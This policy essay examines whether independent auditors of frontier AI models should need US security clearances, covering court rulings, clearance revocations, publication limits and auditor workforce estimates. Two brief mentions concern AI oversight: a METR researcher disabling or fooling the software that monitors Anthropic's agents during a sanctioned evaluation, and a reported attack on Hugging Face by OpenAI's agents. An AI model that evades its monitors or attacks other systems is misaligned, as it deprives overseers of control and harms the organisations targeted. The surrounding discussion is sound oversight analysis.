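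The 72-hour deadline could create a problem if the danger involved classified information. Suppose an evaluator found that a model could break into a kind of computer network the government uses. Officials might know from a classified test that the same model could disable the network completely, but they couldn't tell an uncleared evaluator. The evaluator would send Commerce an incomplete warning, and someone with a clearance would have to connect it to the classified test result before the department went to court.

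### One audit with two teams

The Virginia evaluator could combine these routes in a single audit. If the six citizens it proposed received clearances, CAISI would hire them to run the classified hacking test in a government building. National laboratory scientists would grade the answers to the nuclear questions. The British director and the foreign engineers would examine the weights and security plan at the developer's office after an ordinary background check.

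This would let most of the staff work without clearances. But if the model exploited a secret weakness in a government network, the cleared team couldn't tell the engineers at the developer's office. The engineers would have to look for the cause without knowing what the model had done, unless officials approved an unclassified description of the problem.

The evaluator would also need someone to write the final report. The British director could sign the unclassified part, but she could not check the classified test herself. A cleared American could read both parts only if the developer also let him see its secrets. His contracts with the government and the developer would matter as much as his clearance.

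## What clearance does to an auditor's independence

Whoever signs the evaluator's final report, readers will want to know whether anyone could have put pressure on the auditors. An auditor can be independent in several ways:

- *Independence from the audited company* means that the developer can't reward a kind report or punish a harsh one.
- *Independence from the government* means that officials can't do so either.
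- *Freedom to publish* means that the auditor can tell the public what it found, even if the findings embarrass the developer or the government.

An auditor may have one kind of independence without the others. A government laboratory could have no obligations to a developer and still be unable to publish anything about the developer's models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from commercial and political influence. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues add that evaluators must be able to communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, data and model access.

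A clearance can make an auditor less dependent on the developer, but also more dependent on the government and less free to publish. The main argument against requiring one concerns the government:

1. The executive branch can withdraw a clearance, and courts will rarely review its decision.
2. An auditor whose work requires a clearance therefore depends on the executive.
3. The executive buys from AI companies, promotes them and quarrels with them, so it cares what audits conclude.
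4. The auditor therefore has a reason to soften findings that officials would dislike.

There is also a danger that auditors will make their reports harsher, because an administration that is trying to ban a developer would welcome a harsh report, just as one that is promoting a developer would welcome a mild one.

### When courts review a lost clearance

Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a Navy submarine base in Washington state when the Navy denied him a clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not decide whether the denial was justified. According to the National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors*, the Court saw such decisions as predictions about who might compromise secrets. The Court left them to the responsible agency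 unless Congress clearly provides otherwise.

*Egan* was about one board's powers under one statute, but officials and scholars often cite it for much broader presidential powers, as Fisher (2009) points out in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*. Some courts have also applied it broadly. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to hear Nathan Mowery's claims of religious discrimination and retaliation after the CIA stopped processing him for a post. The CIA said it had not formally denied him a clearance, but the court treated its psychological assessment as the same kind of security judgement.

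Courts have not settled how to handle claims that revoking a clearance violated the Constitution. *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights* reports that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had never taken up a challenge to the merits of an individual clearance decision, though several of its judges were open to reconsidering or clarifying the doctrine.

The question is now before that court in the case of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents government whistleblowers. Zaid had held clearances for over two decades and had seen classified information for particular cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Appeals Revival of Whistleblower Lawyer's Clearance* (2026). An AI auditor might similarly see classified information for particular tests. In March 2025 President Trump ordered every agency head to revoke the clearances of Zaid and others,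 including Hillary Clinton and Kamala Harris. Zaid's lawyer says Zaid received no notice, investigation, interview or chance to appeal, according to Law&Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*.

Zaid sued, and on 23 December 2025 District Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to reinstate his clearance, describing the case as one of "retribution" against a lawyer for representing whistleblowers (Bloomberg Government, *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance*, 2025). The government complied in January but left open the possibility of revoking the clearance again for new reasons (Foretek, *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid*, 2026). Although he won, Zaid had been without his clearance for more than nine months, during which an auditor in his position would have missed nine 30-day model reviews.

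Lower-court judges have also struck down orders that Trump issued against four law firms in 2025. The orders targeted Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey over lawyers they had hired and cases they had taken. They suspended the clearances of the firms' employees, restricted their access to federal buildings and officials, and made government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to CBS News' *DOJ asks appeals court to restore Trump's executive orders targeting law firms*.

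The D.C. Circuit heard the government's appeals in the Zaid and law firm cases on 14 May 2026. Government lawyer Abhishek Kambli said that courts could not review an order denying clearances even if it targeted all Catholics or all Jews (Curriden, 2026, *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals*). He said the only remedies were impeachment, elections and a change in the law (Law&Crime, *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*). On 19 November Paul Clement, who had argued for the firms, still spoke of the ruling as pending (Simson, 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*).

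A lawyer cited in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* sees the clearance suspensions as one of the government's best chances of a partial win. A firm could therefore keep the right to enter federal buildings but lose the right to read classified files. A law firm might tolerate this, but an auditor of classified tests could no longer do the job.

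### What a hearing would protect

On paper, Grace's right to a hearing gives her better protection than Zaid had, because an official who disliked her report couldn't cancel her clearance without explanation.

The government can bypass the hearing. The 1960 order that created it lets the head of a department personally revoke access without the usual procedures if following them would be inconsistent with national security. A president can also amend the order or, as in Zaid's case, tell every agency what to decide.

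Two appeals courts took different approaches in 2026 to agencies that skipped their own procedures, although neither case concerned clearances. In July the Fourth Circuit ruled that intelligence agencies had to offer reassignment and appeals to officers they wanted to fire, despite their directors' broad discretion, according to Law&Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents*. In September the D.C. Circuit excused as harmless error the Defense Department's failure to take required steps before excluding Anthropic from its supply chain, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. If courts applied the D.C. Circuit's approach to clearances, an agency could skip Grace's hearing and argue that it would not have changed the decision.

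The public may also be unable to tell a justified revocation from a vindictive one. On 7 August 2026 the Pentagon announced on social media that it had revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary and a critic of the administration. Newspapers had quoted his concerns about the rushed conversion of a jet for the President. The Pentagon said he had disclosed classified information about the aircraft, which he denied. His lawyer, Zaid, said the Pentagon had not specified what the information was, according to Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026). If officials made the same accusation against an auditor after a critical report, readers would have no way to check it.

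Officials often don't need to revoke a clearance to end an auditor's access. CAISI could let the evaluator's contract lapse, which would end Grace's access without giving her a right to a hearing. It could still do this even if the D.C. Circuit ruled for Zaid on every point.

### How much an auditor would lose

In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. The order also suspended clearances at organisations associated with Krebs, including the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, where he was an executive. SentinelOne said it would cooperate with the review and expected no material effect on its business because fewer than ten of its employees held clearances. Krebs resigned a week after the order.

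SentinelOne could withstand the suspension because it had more than 2,000 employees and sold most of its products without using a clearance. The evaluator in Virginia would have six cleared employees and one classified contract. If those employees lost their clearances, the evaluator would lose the contract, though it could still audit developers at their offices. A firm that did only classified audits might have to close.

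Instead of acting against all six, the government might need only to revoke the chief executive's clearance, because the loss of one officer's clearance can endanger the whole company's eligibility, as the National Law Review notes. Section 117.9 does not provide companies with a hearing like the one Grace could request.

An auditor therefore depends more on the executive when more of its work is classified. It could reduce this dependence by keeping enough unclassified work to survive without CAISI, but that work comes from developers, who would then have more influence over the auditor.

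### What officials want from an audit

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows how strongly the government can care about an AI company's safety claims. The department began using Claude in March 2025 and later insisted that it be available for all lawful uses. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

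The courts have split over two designations of Anthropic. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The statute in that case doesn't require hostile intent, and the majority found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed similar rulings before.

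The majority took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. An auditor can test for that. If the evaluator had run Claude through simulated military operations in April 2026, the result would have helped Anthropic in court if the model kept working and the department if it shut down. DCSA, which supervises the evaluator's clearance, is part of that department. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that DCSA has used clearances to influence an AI evaluator, but the evaluator would know that DCSA answers to a department with a stake in the result.

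Officials may also have less visible interests. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that a government export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days that summer, and that about 100 organisations had approved access under the review process that followed Executive Order 14409. The government had published no criteria for choosing them. An auditor seeking access would not know whether a critical report would count against it.

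### Whether auditors would give way

Law firms have responded to this kind of pressure in different ways. Four sued and won in the lower courts. Paul Weiss pledged $40 million of free legal work to causes the administration backed, and the White House withdrew its order against the firm. Other major firms made deals before any order arrived and collectively promised hundreds of millions of dollars in free work, according to the Associated Press' *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump's sanctions against them* (2026).

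The law firms' deals show that a threat can change the behaviour of firms that the government has not yet punished. They don't show how much of the effect came from clearances, because the orders also threatened the firms' contracts and clients. Auditors might behave better than lawyers facing the loss of their biggest clients. They might also behave worse, because an audit team can soften a paragraph without anyone outside noticing, while a law firm's settlement is at least public.

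Uncleared auditors also face pressure. Developers decide who may examine their models, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African AI evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. The sample is small and the study did not concern clearances, but any auditor who works on someone else's computers, with their permission, faces the same difficulty.

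Adding a clearance could make this worse. Suppose a developer ends access for one in ten auditors who write critical reports, and the government independently does the same. An auditor who needs only the developer's consent has a 10 percent chance of losing access after a critical report, while one who needs both has a 19 percent chance. These figures are invented, but requiring a second consent can only add to the risk unless the government also takes away some of the developer's power. A law requiring developers to admit cleared auditors, paid by the government, would do that, but the auditors would then depend on the government instead of the developer.

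A clearance also lets auditors check claims they would otherwise have to accept. Suppose a developer says it has fixed every weakness the NSA found in a classified test. If the NSA agreed that Grace needed to see its findings, she could read them and try the attacks again. Her uncleared colleagues could report only that the developer had made the claim. Grace could also discover that the NSA's test was poor. Although she depends on the government more than uncleared auditors do, she may be the only outsider who can find its mistakes.

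### An auditor sponsored by the company it audits

A cleared contractor can sponsor another organisation for a facility clearance. Suppose a developer with a Top Secret facility clearance has a contract to put its model on a military network, and the contract calls for an outside test. The developer could hire an evaluator as its subcontractor and sponsor it. The developer would then have chosen its auditor, paid it and started the process that let the auditor see the evidence.

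DCSA, not the developer, would decide whether to grant the clearance, and under the rules in the eCFR other agencies generally should not repeat the process once that decision is final. If the evaluator later won a CAISI contract, it could keep its clearance without the developer. Until then, the developer could end the subcontract after a critical report, and the evaluator could lose its clearance along with the work.

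Some existing rules would make this harder. A developer couldn't sponsor the evaluator for a clearance for a purely private audit. Federal purchasing rules also require contracting officers to look for conflicts of interest, and they restrict companies from evaluating their own products for the government without safeguards. An officer who noticed the subcontract could insist on a different evaluator.

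The nine conditions in section 117.9 would not detect the problem. They include integrity and lawful conduct, but none covers whether an applicant will be judging its sponsor's work. DCSA is concerned with whether the evaluator can keep secrets, which even a lenient auditor might do very well.

The simplest remedy is to let only government agencies sponsor clearances for organisations that audit AI developers. The NISPOM already has such a rule for limited clearances, and an agency could apply it in its own contracts without waiting for Congress. The rule would remove the developer's control over the auditor's clearance but make the auditor more dependent on the agency.

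### What a cleared auditor may publish

Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book in 1977 about the fall of Saigon. He had signed an agreement to submit anything he wrote about the agency for approval, but he didn't submit the book. The government sued, and accepted for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still ruled that he had broken his agreement and made him hand over his profits.

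Having an agency read a manuscript before it is published is called *prepublication review*. Five former officials later challenged the system as too vague and too slow, and the Fourth Circuit upheld it in 2021 in *Edgar v. Haines*. Snepp was a government employee, but the ruling in his case relied on his agreement and his position of trust, so a contractor who signed similar terms would probably be bound by them too.

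The restrictions depend on what an auditor signs. Grace's Secret clearance comes with a standard nondisclosure agreement that forbids her to reveal classified information. If she isn't sure whether something is classified, she must ask an official before disclosing it, but she doesn't have to submit everything she writes for review. A colleague with access to sensitive compartmented information would sign a stricter agreement, which requires review of any writing that touches on that information. The agency has up to 30 working days (about six weeks) to respond, which is longer than a 30-day model review.

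The evaluator itself faces a wider restriction, because the NISPOM forbids contractors to release even unclassified information about a classified contract without the review the contract specifies. The British research director could not publish the evaluator's unclassified notes on the CAISI test without permission, even though she has never seen classified information or signed a government agreement.

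Suppose the cleared team concludes that the NSA's benchmark is too lenient, so that a dangerous model has escaped review. The evaluator would need the government's approval to publish a criticism of the government. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment, and it encourages people with authorised access to challenge classifications they think improper. Grace could bring such a challenge, unlike her uncleared colleagues. But the agency has 60 days to give its first answer, and the developer could release the model in that time.

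Secrecy can also extend beyond what is classified. Days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, his administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to De Mooy. If CAISI can't publish its own assessments, its contractors are unlikely to be able to publish theirs, whether or not they hold clearances. But a private evaluator working for a developer may have signed equally strict terms, so the fair comparison is between that evaluator's contract and the CAISI contractor's.

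### Ways to protect a cleared auditor

Each of the main safeguards deals with a different source of pressure.

| Safeguard | What it would make harder | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed term for the auditor | Dropping the auditor after one critical report | The government revokes its clearance, or declines to renew it when the term ends |
| A neutral sponsor | Choosing an auditor because it is lenient | DCSA refuses the clearance, or the NSA withholds the benchmark |
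| Uncleared colleagues who publish | Suppressing findings that involve no classified information | The developer blocks publication, or the government punishes the cleared staff |
| Reports to Congress | Burying a classified finding inside the executive branch | Congress ignores it, and the public never learns of it |

A fixed term works best if it is long and can't be renewed. The head of GAO serves a single 15-year term, so he or she doesn't have to worry about reappointment. An audit firm couldn't easily have the same arrangement, because the government can ordinarily end federal contracts for its own convenience. Congress would have to restrict that power for AI audits. A single term would also force out experienced auditors in a field that has few of them.

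The best sponsor would be an office with no stake in whether a model is released. Inspectors general choose the accounting firms that audit agencies, but Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. GAO might be a better choice because it answers to Congress. It could select the evaluator and sponsor its clearance, although the executive branch would still vet the evaluator and hold the classified information.

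The easiest safeguard is to let uncleared colleagues publish. The British director could write about the tests her team ran at the developer's office, as long as the cleared team had told her nothing secret. But the order against SentinelOne suspended people's clearances just for working with Krebs, so if the director criticised the government, her six cleared colleagues could have theirs suspended too. It would be safer to have one organisation do the classified tests and a separate one publish. The publishing organisation would have no classified contract for officials to take away, and the NISPOM's restriction on contractors' publications would not apply to it.

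Reports to Congress would help with findings that really are secret. The evaluator could send its classified report to the intelligence committees the same day CAISI received it, so officials couldn't soften or delay it first. The standard nondisclosure agreement preserves existing rights to communicate with Congress, but a contract should name the committees and the date, so Grace never has to work out whether she is allowed to send the report. Committees whose majority supports the President may do nothing, though their minority members would also have the report.

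De Mooy proposes that the government publish yearly unclassified figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, and give the public prompt notice of any restriction. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could bring the system up for reauthorisation. An audit contract could similarly list in advance what the evaluator may always publish, such as the date of a test, whether the evaluator finished it, and whether the government withheld the conclusion. Officials would then have to agree to these disclosures before they knew whether the results were embarrassing.

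Congress could also let judges review an auditor's claim that the government withdrew a clearance because of an audit finding. *Egan* allows for this, since it applies only where Congress has not clearly provided otherwise. The government would probably argue that such a law intruded on the President's constitutional powers, and the auditor could still wait many months for a ruling, so simultaneous reports to Congress and a separate organisation that can publish are probably more useful to an auditor than a right to sue.

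## How many auditors a clearance requirement would leave

A clearance requirement can exclude people, such as the Virginia evaluator's eight foreign engineers, and firms, such as one with a foreign investor on its board. Either exclusion can cause a shortage by itself. Twenty cleared engineers can't do a classified audit if none of their employers has a facility clearance, and a cleared firm may have nobody to send if its specialists are British.

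### The organisations that evaluate frontier models

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. METR and Apollo Research are two of the best known.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it extensive free access to their models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) shows how much a team of this size can do. For a report published in May, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One of its researchers also spent weeks inside Anthropic and managed to disable or fool the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The secrets involved in this work belonged to the companies, so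 METR needed their permission rather than a clearance.

If METR wanted a clearance, its income would raise questions about foreign influence. Its donors include the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Both are friendly public bodies, so the US government might easily accept the funding, but METR would still have to disclose and explain it.

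Apollo Research would have a harder time. In mid-2026 it told job applicants that it had a team of about 35 in London and elsewhere in Europe and was starting an office in San Francisco. In January it had announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and cited growing demand for its evaluations (Apollo Research (2026)). It opens every role in both cities and sponsors visas, which helps it find good researchers but also means that many of them may not be American. The San Francisco office could hire US citizens for classified work, but any London manager with influence over that work would have to be a citizen too or formally step aside from it.

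Other groups include Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies how models behave. Large firms have also taken an interest. The private auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues has a contributor from UL Solutions, a big product-testing company.

### Who will need an audit

According to Mondaq, Illinois has passed SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models. The audits are due to begin in 2028. California's lawmakers have focused on who may do such work. As debated in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers that volunteered, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state.

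Six AI companies also agreed to outside checks in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It has four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify one testing method, so each company can apparently choose an auditor that suits it.

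In Congress, the main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July. It would create two kinds of work for auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would need an independent audit every year. The auditor would check whether the company follows its own published safety framework.
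- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have to retain a licensed *independent verification organisation*. This body would assess continuously whether the company's safeguards are good enough, and could see unredacted records at any time.

The bill had not had a floor vote by September, and Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterms. In November Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, was reworking it and might proceed without Obernolte (Politico, cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors and would override only weaker state laws, whereas the July version would have displaced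 the Illinois audit rules altogether.

None of these audits obviously requires classified information. Illinois and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) both use computing power to decide which models are covered, so an auditor wouldn't need to see the NSA's classified benchmark to know whether the law applied. The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules cover independence from the AI industry, methods and technical qualifications, and don't mention clearances. But they let the Commerce Department make "any other rules reasonably necessary" to run the licensing system, and an official could try to add a clearance requirement that way.

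Demand for auditors could grow faster than the number of annual audits suggests, because an evaluator embedded in one company may be busy there all year. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Apollo called later that month for embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. It argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents, such as the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problems arose much earlier in development.

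### A rough count of people

The number of people who could do classified audits is the number of qualified people multiplied by the share who are US citizens, the share of those citizens who would apply, and the share of applicants the government would approve.

METR has 25 technical staff. If about 25 of Apollo's 35 people also do technical work, the two organisations have about 50 technical staff between them. In the low case, these 50 are assumed to be a quarter of everyone qualified to audit a frontier model, and in the high case a tenth.

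| | Low case | High case | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 200 | 500 | Assumed, starting from METR and Apollo |
| Share who are US citizens | 35% | 60% | Assumed |
| Share of citizens willing to apply | 30% | 70% | Assumed |
| Share of applicants approved | 90% | 98% | Low value assumed; high value is DOHA's figure for applications and reinvestigations |
| Cleared auditors | 19 | 206 | Calculated |

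The high estimate is about eleven times the low one, so neither should be treated as a forecast. The calculation is more useful for comparing the filters. In the low case, the total would rise from 19 to only 21 if the government approved every applicant, to 54 if citizenship didn't matter, and to 63 if every citizen were willing to apply. In the high case, dropping the citizenship rule would add the most auditors, raising the total from 206 to 343.

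The approval rate has little effect on the number of auditors, even if the assumed rate is badly wrong. If the government turned away three in ten AI researchers, far more than it does in general, the low case would fall from 19 people to about 15. Faster or more generous adjudication therefore can't do much about a shortage. However, people who expect a refusal may never apply, and the calculation counts them as unwilling.

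The share of researchers who are US citizens is hard to estimate because country of birth and country of first degree are poor proxies for current citizenship. Someone who grew up in Chengdu may now be an American citizen, while a German with a green card and a Stanford doctorate is not. The share also depends on which researchers are counted, since METR's staff in California and Apollo's in London probably have quite different mixes of citizenship.

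How many researchers would be willing to apply is even less certain. An applicant has to give up cannabis, answer intrusive questions and perhaps wait months for a decision. A clearance would let her see some government secrets, but she can do most frontier AI auditing without them. A researcher who cares about the NSA's benchmark may still think it worthwhile, but one who studies whether chatbots manipulate their users probably won't.

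Training more auditors would help less than one might expect from the number trained. Brundage and colleagues want to recruit academics, including graduate students, because many already have the technical skills. METR says it has hired from top doctoral programmes. But many doctoral students in American computer science departments are foreign citizens. If the field trained 100 more people and only 20 of them were citizens, the low-case estimate would rise by five cleared auditors.

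### How much work 19 people could do

Suppose each of the six companies in the White House accord had an annual audit that took five people four months. One team could do three audits a year, so two teams, or ten people, could audit all six companies. The low case leaves at least that many auditors.

Suppose each company also had three embedded evaluators all year. That would take another 18 people, for a total of 28. The low case would then be nine people short, while the high case would still have plenty. These workloads are invented, but they show that a shortage depends heavily on whether auditors visit once a year or stay all year.

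Specialisation makes the problem worse. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team and can't audit a role it lacks. That is probably too strict, since a good engineer can often check work outside her specialty. Still, 19 cleared people might include six experts on hacking and nobody who understands how the developer trains its models.

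How the 19 are distributed among firms also matters. If they were spread evenly over ten organisations, most would have two each and none could field a team of five. Each organisation would also need its own sponsor, security officer and cleared managers before its people could work on a classified contract. Moving all 19 into one firm would solve this, but every developer would then have the same auditor, and one leak or lost facility clearance could affect all the developers.

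### Whether large contractors would take over

Big defence contractors and consultancies would start with an advantage because many already have facility clearances, security staff and government customers who can sponsor more work. They can also move a cleared employee from one contract to another, while the Virginia evaluator would have to wait an average of 197 days for a new Secret clearance.

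Fixed costs also weigh more heavily on a small group. Lyndon Lattie's five-person company received a quote of nearly $200,000 for cybersecurity certification, or almost $40,000 per person. A contractor with 5,000 staff would pay more in total because it has more systems to check, but it would have to pay nearly $200 million to match that cost per person.

The clearance system has a similar pattern. Contractors don't pay the government for background investigations, but they need someone to run the security program. If we assume that the Virginia evaluator's operations manager costs $150,000 a year and spends half her time on it, the program would cost $75,000 a year, or $12,500 for each of the six people with clearances. A firm with 600 cleared employees would need more than half a manager, but not the fifty managers that the same ratio implies, so it would spend less per cleared person.

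Pay could push people towards large firms too. Employers have a reason to offer more to someone who is already cleared, because she can start classified work at once. The cost of waiting for a clearance gives a rough idea of how much more. Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, a 2025 advert for a London job, offered the equivalent of about $135,000 to $270,000. An engineer on $200,000 would earn about $108,000 during a 197-day wait. If she could do only half her normal work in that time, her employer would lose about $54,000, and could pay up to that much extra to hire a cleared person instead.

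The Virginia evaluator would lose less than that, because it could send an uncleared recruit to a developer's office while she waited for her clearance. A contractor that did only classified work might have nothing for her to do, so it would have more reason to pay a premium for someone already cleared. It might even find it cheaper to hire Grace away from the evaluator once her clearance came through, and the evaluator would then have to start again with someone else.

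But big contractors can't simply replace METR, because even one with 10,000 cleared employees may have few who can tell whether a frontier model is hiding its capabilities. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to use large firms alongside specialist groups. In a classified audit, a cleared contractor could sponsor the specialists as its subcontractor. The specialists would get access sooner, but they would depend on a large firm that could drop them. The large firm might also sell consulting to the developer it was auditing, though the FRONTIER Act would bar a developer from hiring an annual auditor if either had a financial interest in the other.

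The defence cybersecurity scheme suggests that vetting alone doesn't exclude small organisations, since even a two-person firm reached the security assessment. But a clearance requirement would also make firms find a sponsor and hold a facility clearance, which the scheme doesn't require of assessment firms. The worry about large contractors is therefore reasonable for classified work, but weaker for a requirement limited to background checks.

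### Clearing only part of the team

An audit team can include both cleared and uncleared members. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors. They also want people without formal accreditation to take limited roles, such as technical analysis. Both ideas could apply to classified information.

This would reduce the number of clearances needed. In the example of six companies, suppose two of the five people on each audit team had clearances, along with one of the three embedded evaluators at each company. The work would take four cleared auditors and six cleared evaluators. That is ten people instead of 28, and enough could be found even in the low case.

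Two cleared people is a sensible minimum for a team, because each can check the other's reading of secret evidence. The single cleared evaluator at each company would lack that check. She could consult the cleared members of the audit team, but only if the agency that controlled the information agreed that they needed it too.

The FRONTIER Act would make mixed teams easier by letting a licensed verifier subcontract specialised parts of an assessment. METR, for example, could hire a cleared firm to do a classified hacking test. But the verifier would remain fully responsible for the whole assessment, including a test that none of its own staff could read. METR might reasonably refuse to sign such a report, or insist that at least one of its senior staff be cleared.

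### Borrowing cleared staff from the government

The government could also lend people who already have clearances. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors may be particularly useful in specialised or classified areas, where developers may lack the data or expertise to test their own models. The people who know most about nuclear weapons or foreign hackers often work at national laboratories and intelligence agencies, and they don't need to apply for new clearances.

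A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, might add to this group. According to Mondaq, it orders the creation of an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of leading experts from outside government. If the government cleared these experts in advance, some could join an audit at short notice. But the reserve is meant to help national security agencies, and its members may already work for the AI companies that need auditing.

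Lending government staff to auditors solves the shortage of people without requiring more firms to get facility clearances. A private auditor would lead the audit, and two borrowed officials would do the classified test and report a result the auditor could use. But the officials' careers would still depend on the government, and the auditor would have to take their word that a model had passed, much as the public now has to take the developer's.

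An agency would also have to lend its own experts to private audits for weeks at a time. CAISI's budget would pay for perhaps 40 people, so lending ten would take a quarter of its staff.

### British vetting and allied clearances

The citizenship filter costs so many auditors partly because of how the American rules work. Britain's rules depend more on how long someone has lived in the country. Its main levels are:

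- The *Baseline Personnel Security Standard* is a pre-employment check of identity, right to work, job history and unspent criminal convictions. It isn't formally a clearance.
- The *Counter-Terrorist Check* is for people who work near sensitive sites, people or information, and usually requires about three years' residence in the UK.
- The *Security Check* allows regular access to Secret information and usually requires about five years' residence.
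- *Developed Vetting* allows regular access to Top Secret information and usually requires about ten.

The UK's AI Security Institute has used these levels flexibly. In its 2025 job adverts, it required new staff to pass the baseline standard, strongly preferred people eligible for a Counter-Terrorist Check, and asked for further vetting only in particular roles. It can therefore employ a researcher to test unclassified models without the vetting that an intelligence analyst needs.

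A German engineer who had lived in London for six years could ordinarily seek a Security Check if a British employer sponsored him, but after six years in San Francisco he couldn't get an American clearance at any level. Even with a British clearance, he might be ineligible for some jobs, because Britain reserves some posts for its own nationals and civil service rules exclude some foreigners from government jobs.

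If the United States adopted a residence test, and 70 percent of the low case's researchers met it instead of the 35 percent who are citizens, the number of cleared auditors would double from 19 to about 38. The 70 percent is another assumption, and American officials might approve a smaller share of applicants with close ties abroad. Congress and the intelligence agencies would probably resist the change because it would affect far more than AI auditing.

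Recognizing allies' clearances would be a smaller step. The United States already has security agreements with Britain and other allies that let one government confirm to another that a person or company is cleared. If Britain cleared some of Apollo's London staff, the US government could in principle share classified test material with them through the British government. The US agency would first have to approve that material for release to Britain, and a British public body would have to sponsor the staff.

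An agreement to recognize foreign clearances would help an evaluator's office in London more than the British research director in Virginia. She works for an American contractor, so she would probably still need the narrow American exception for non-citizens, even if she had once held a British clearance. Recognition also would not help an Indian or Chinese researcher in California whose government has no such agreement with Washington.

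Allied governments already test AI models together, and mutual recognition of clearances could build on that work. Adan and colleagues studied three joint exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and Britain, but there is no record that it ran a model itself. Clearance agreements could widen the gap between countries that run the models and those that only write tasks, because countries without an agreement might never see the models' answers to their questions.
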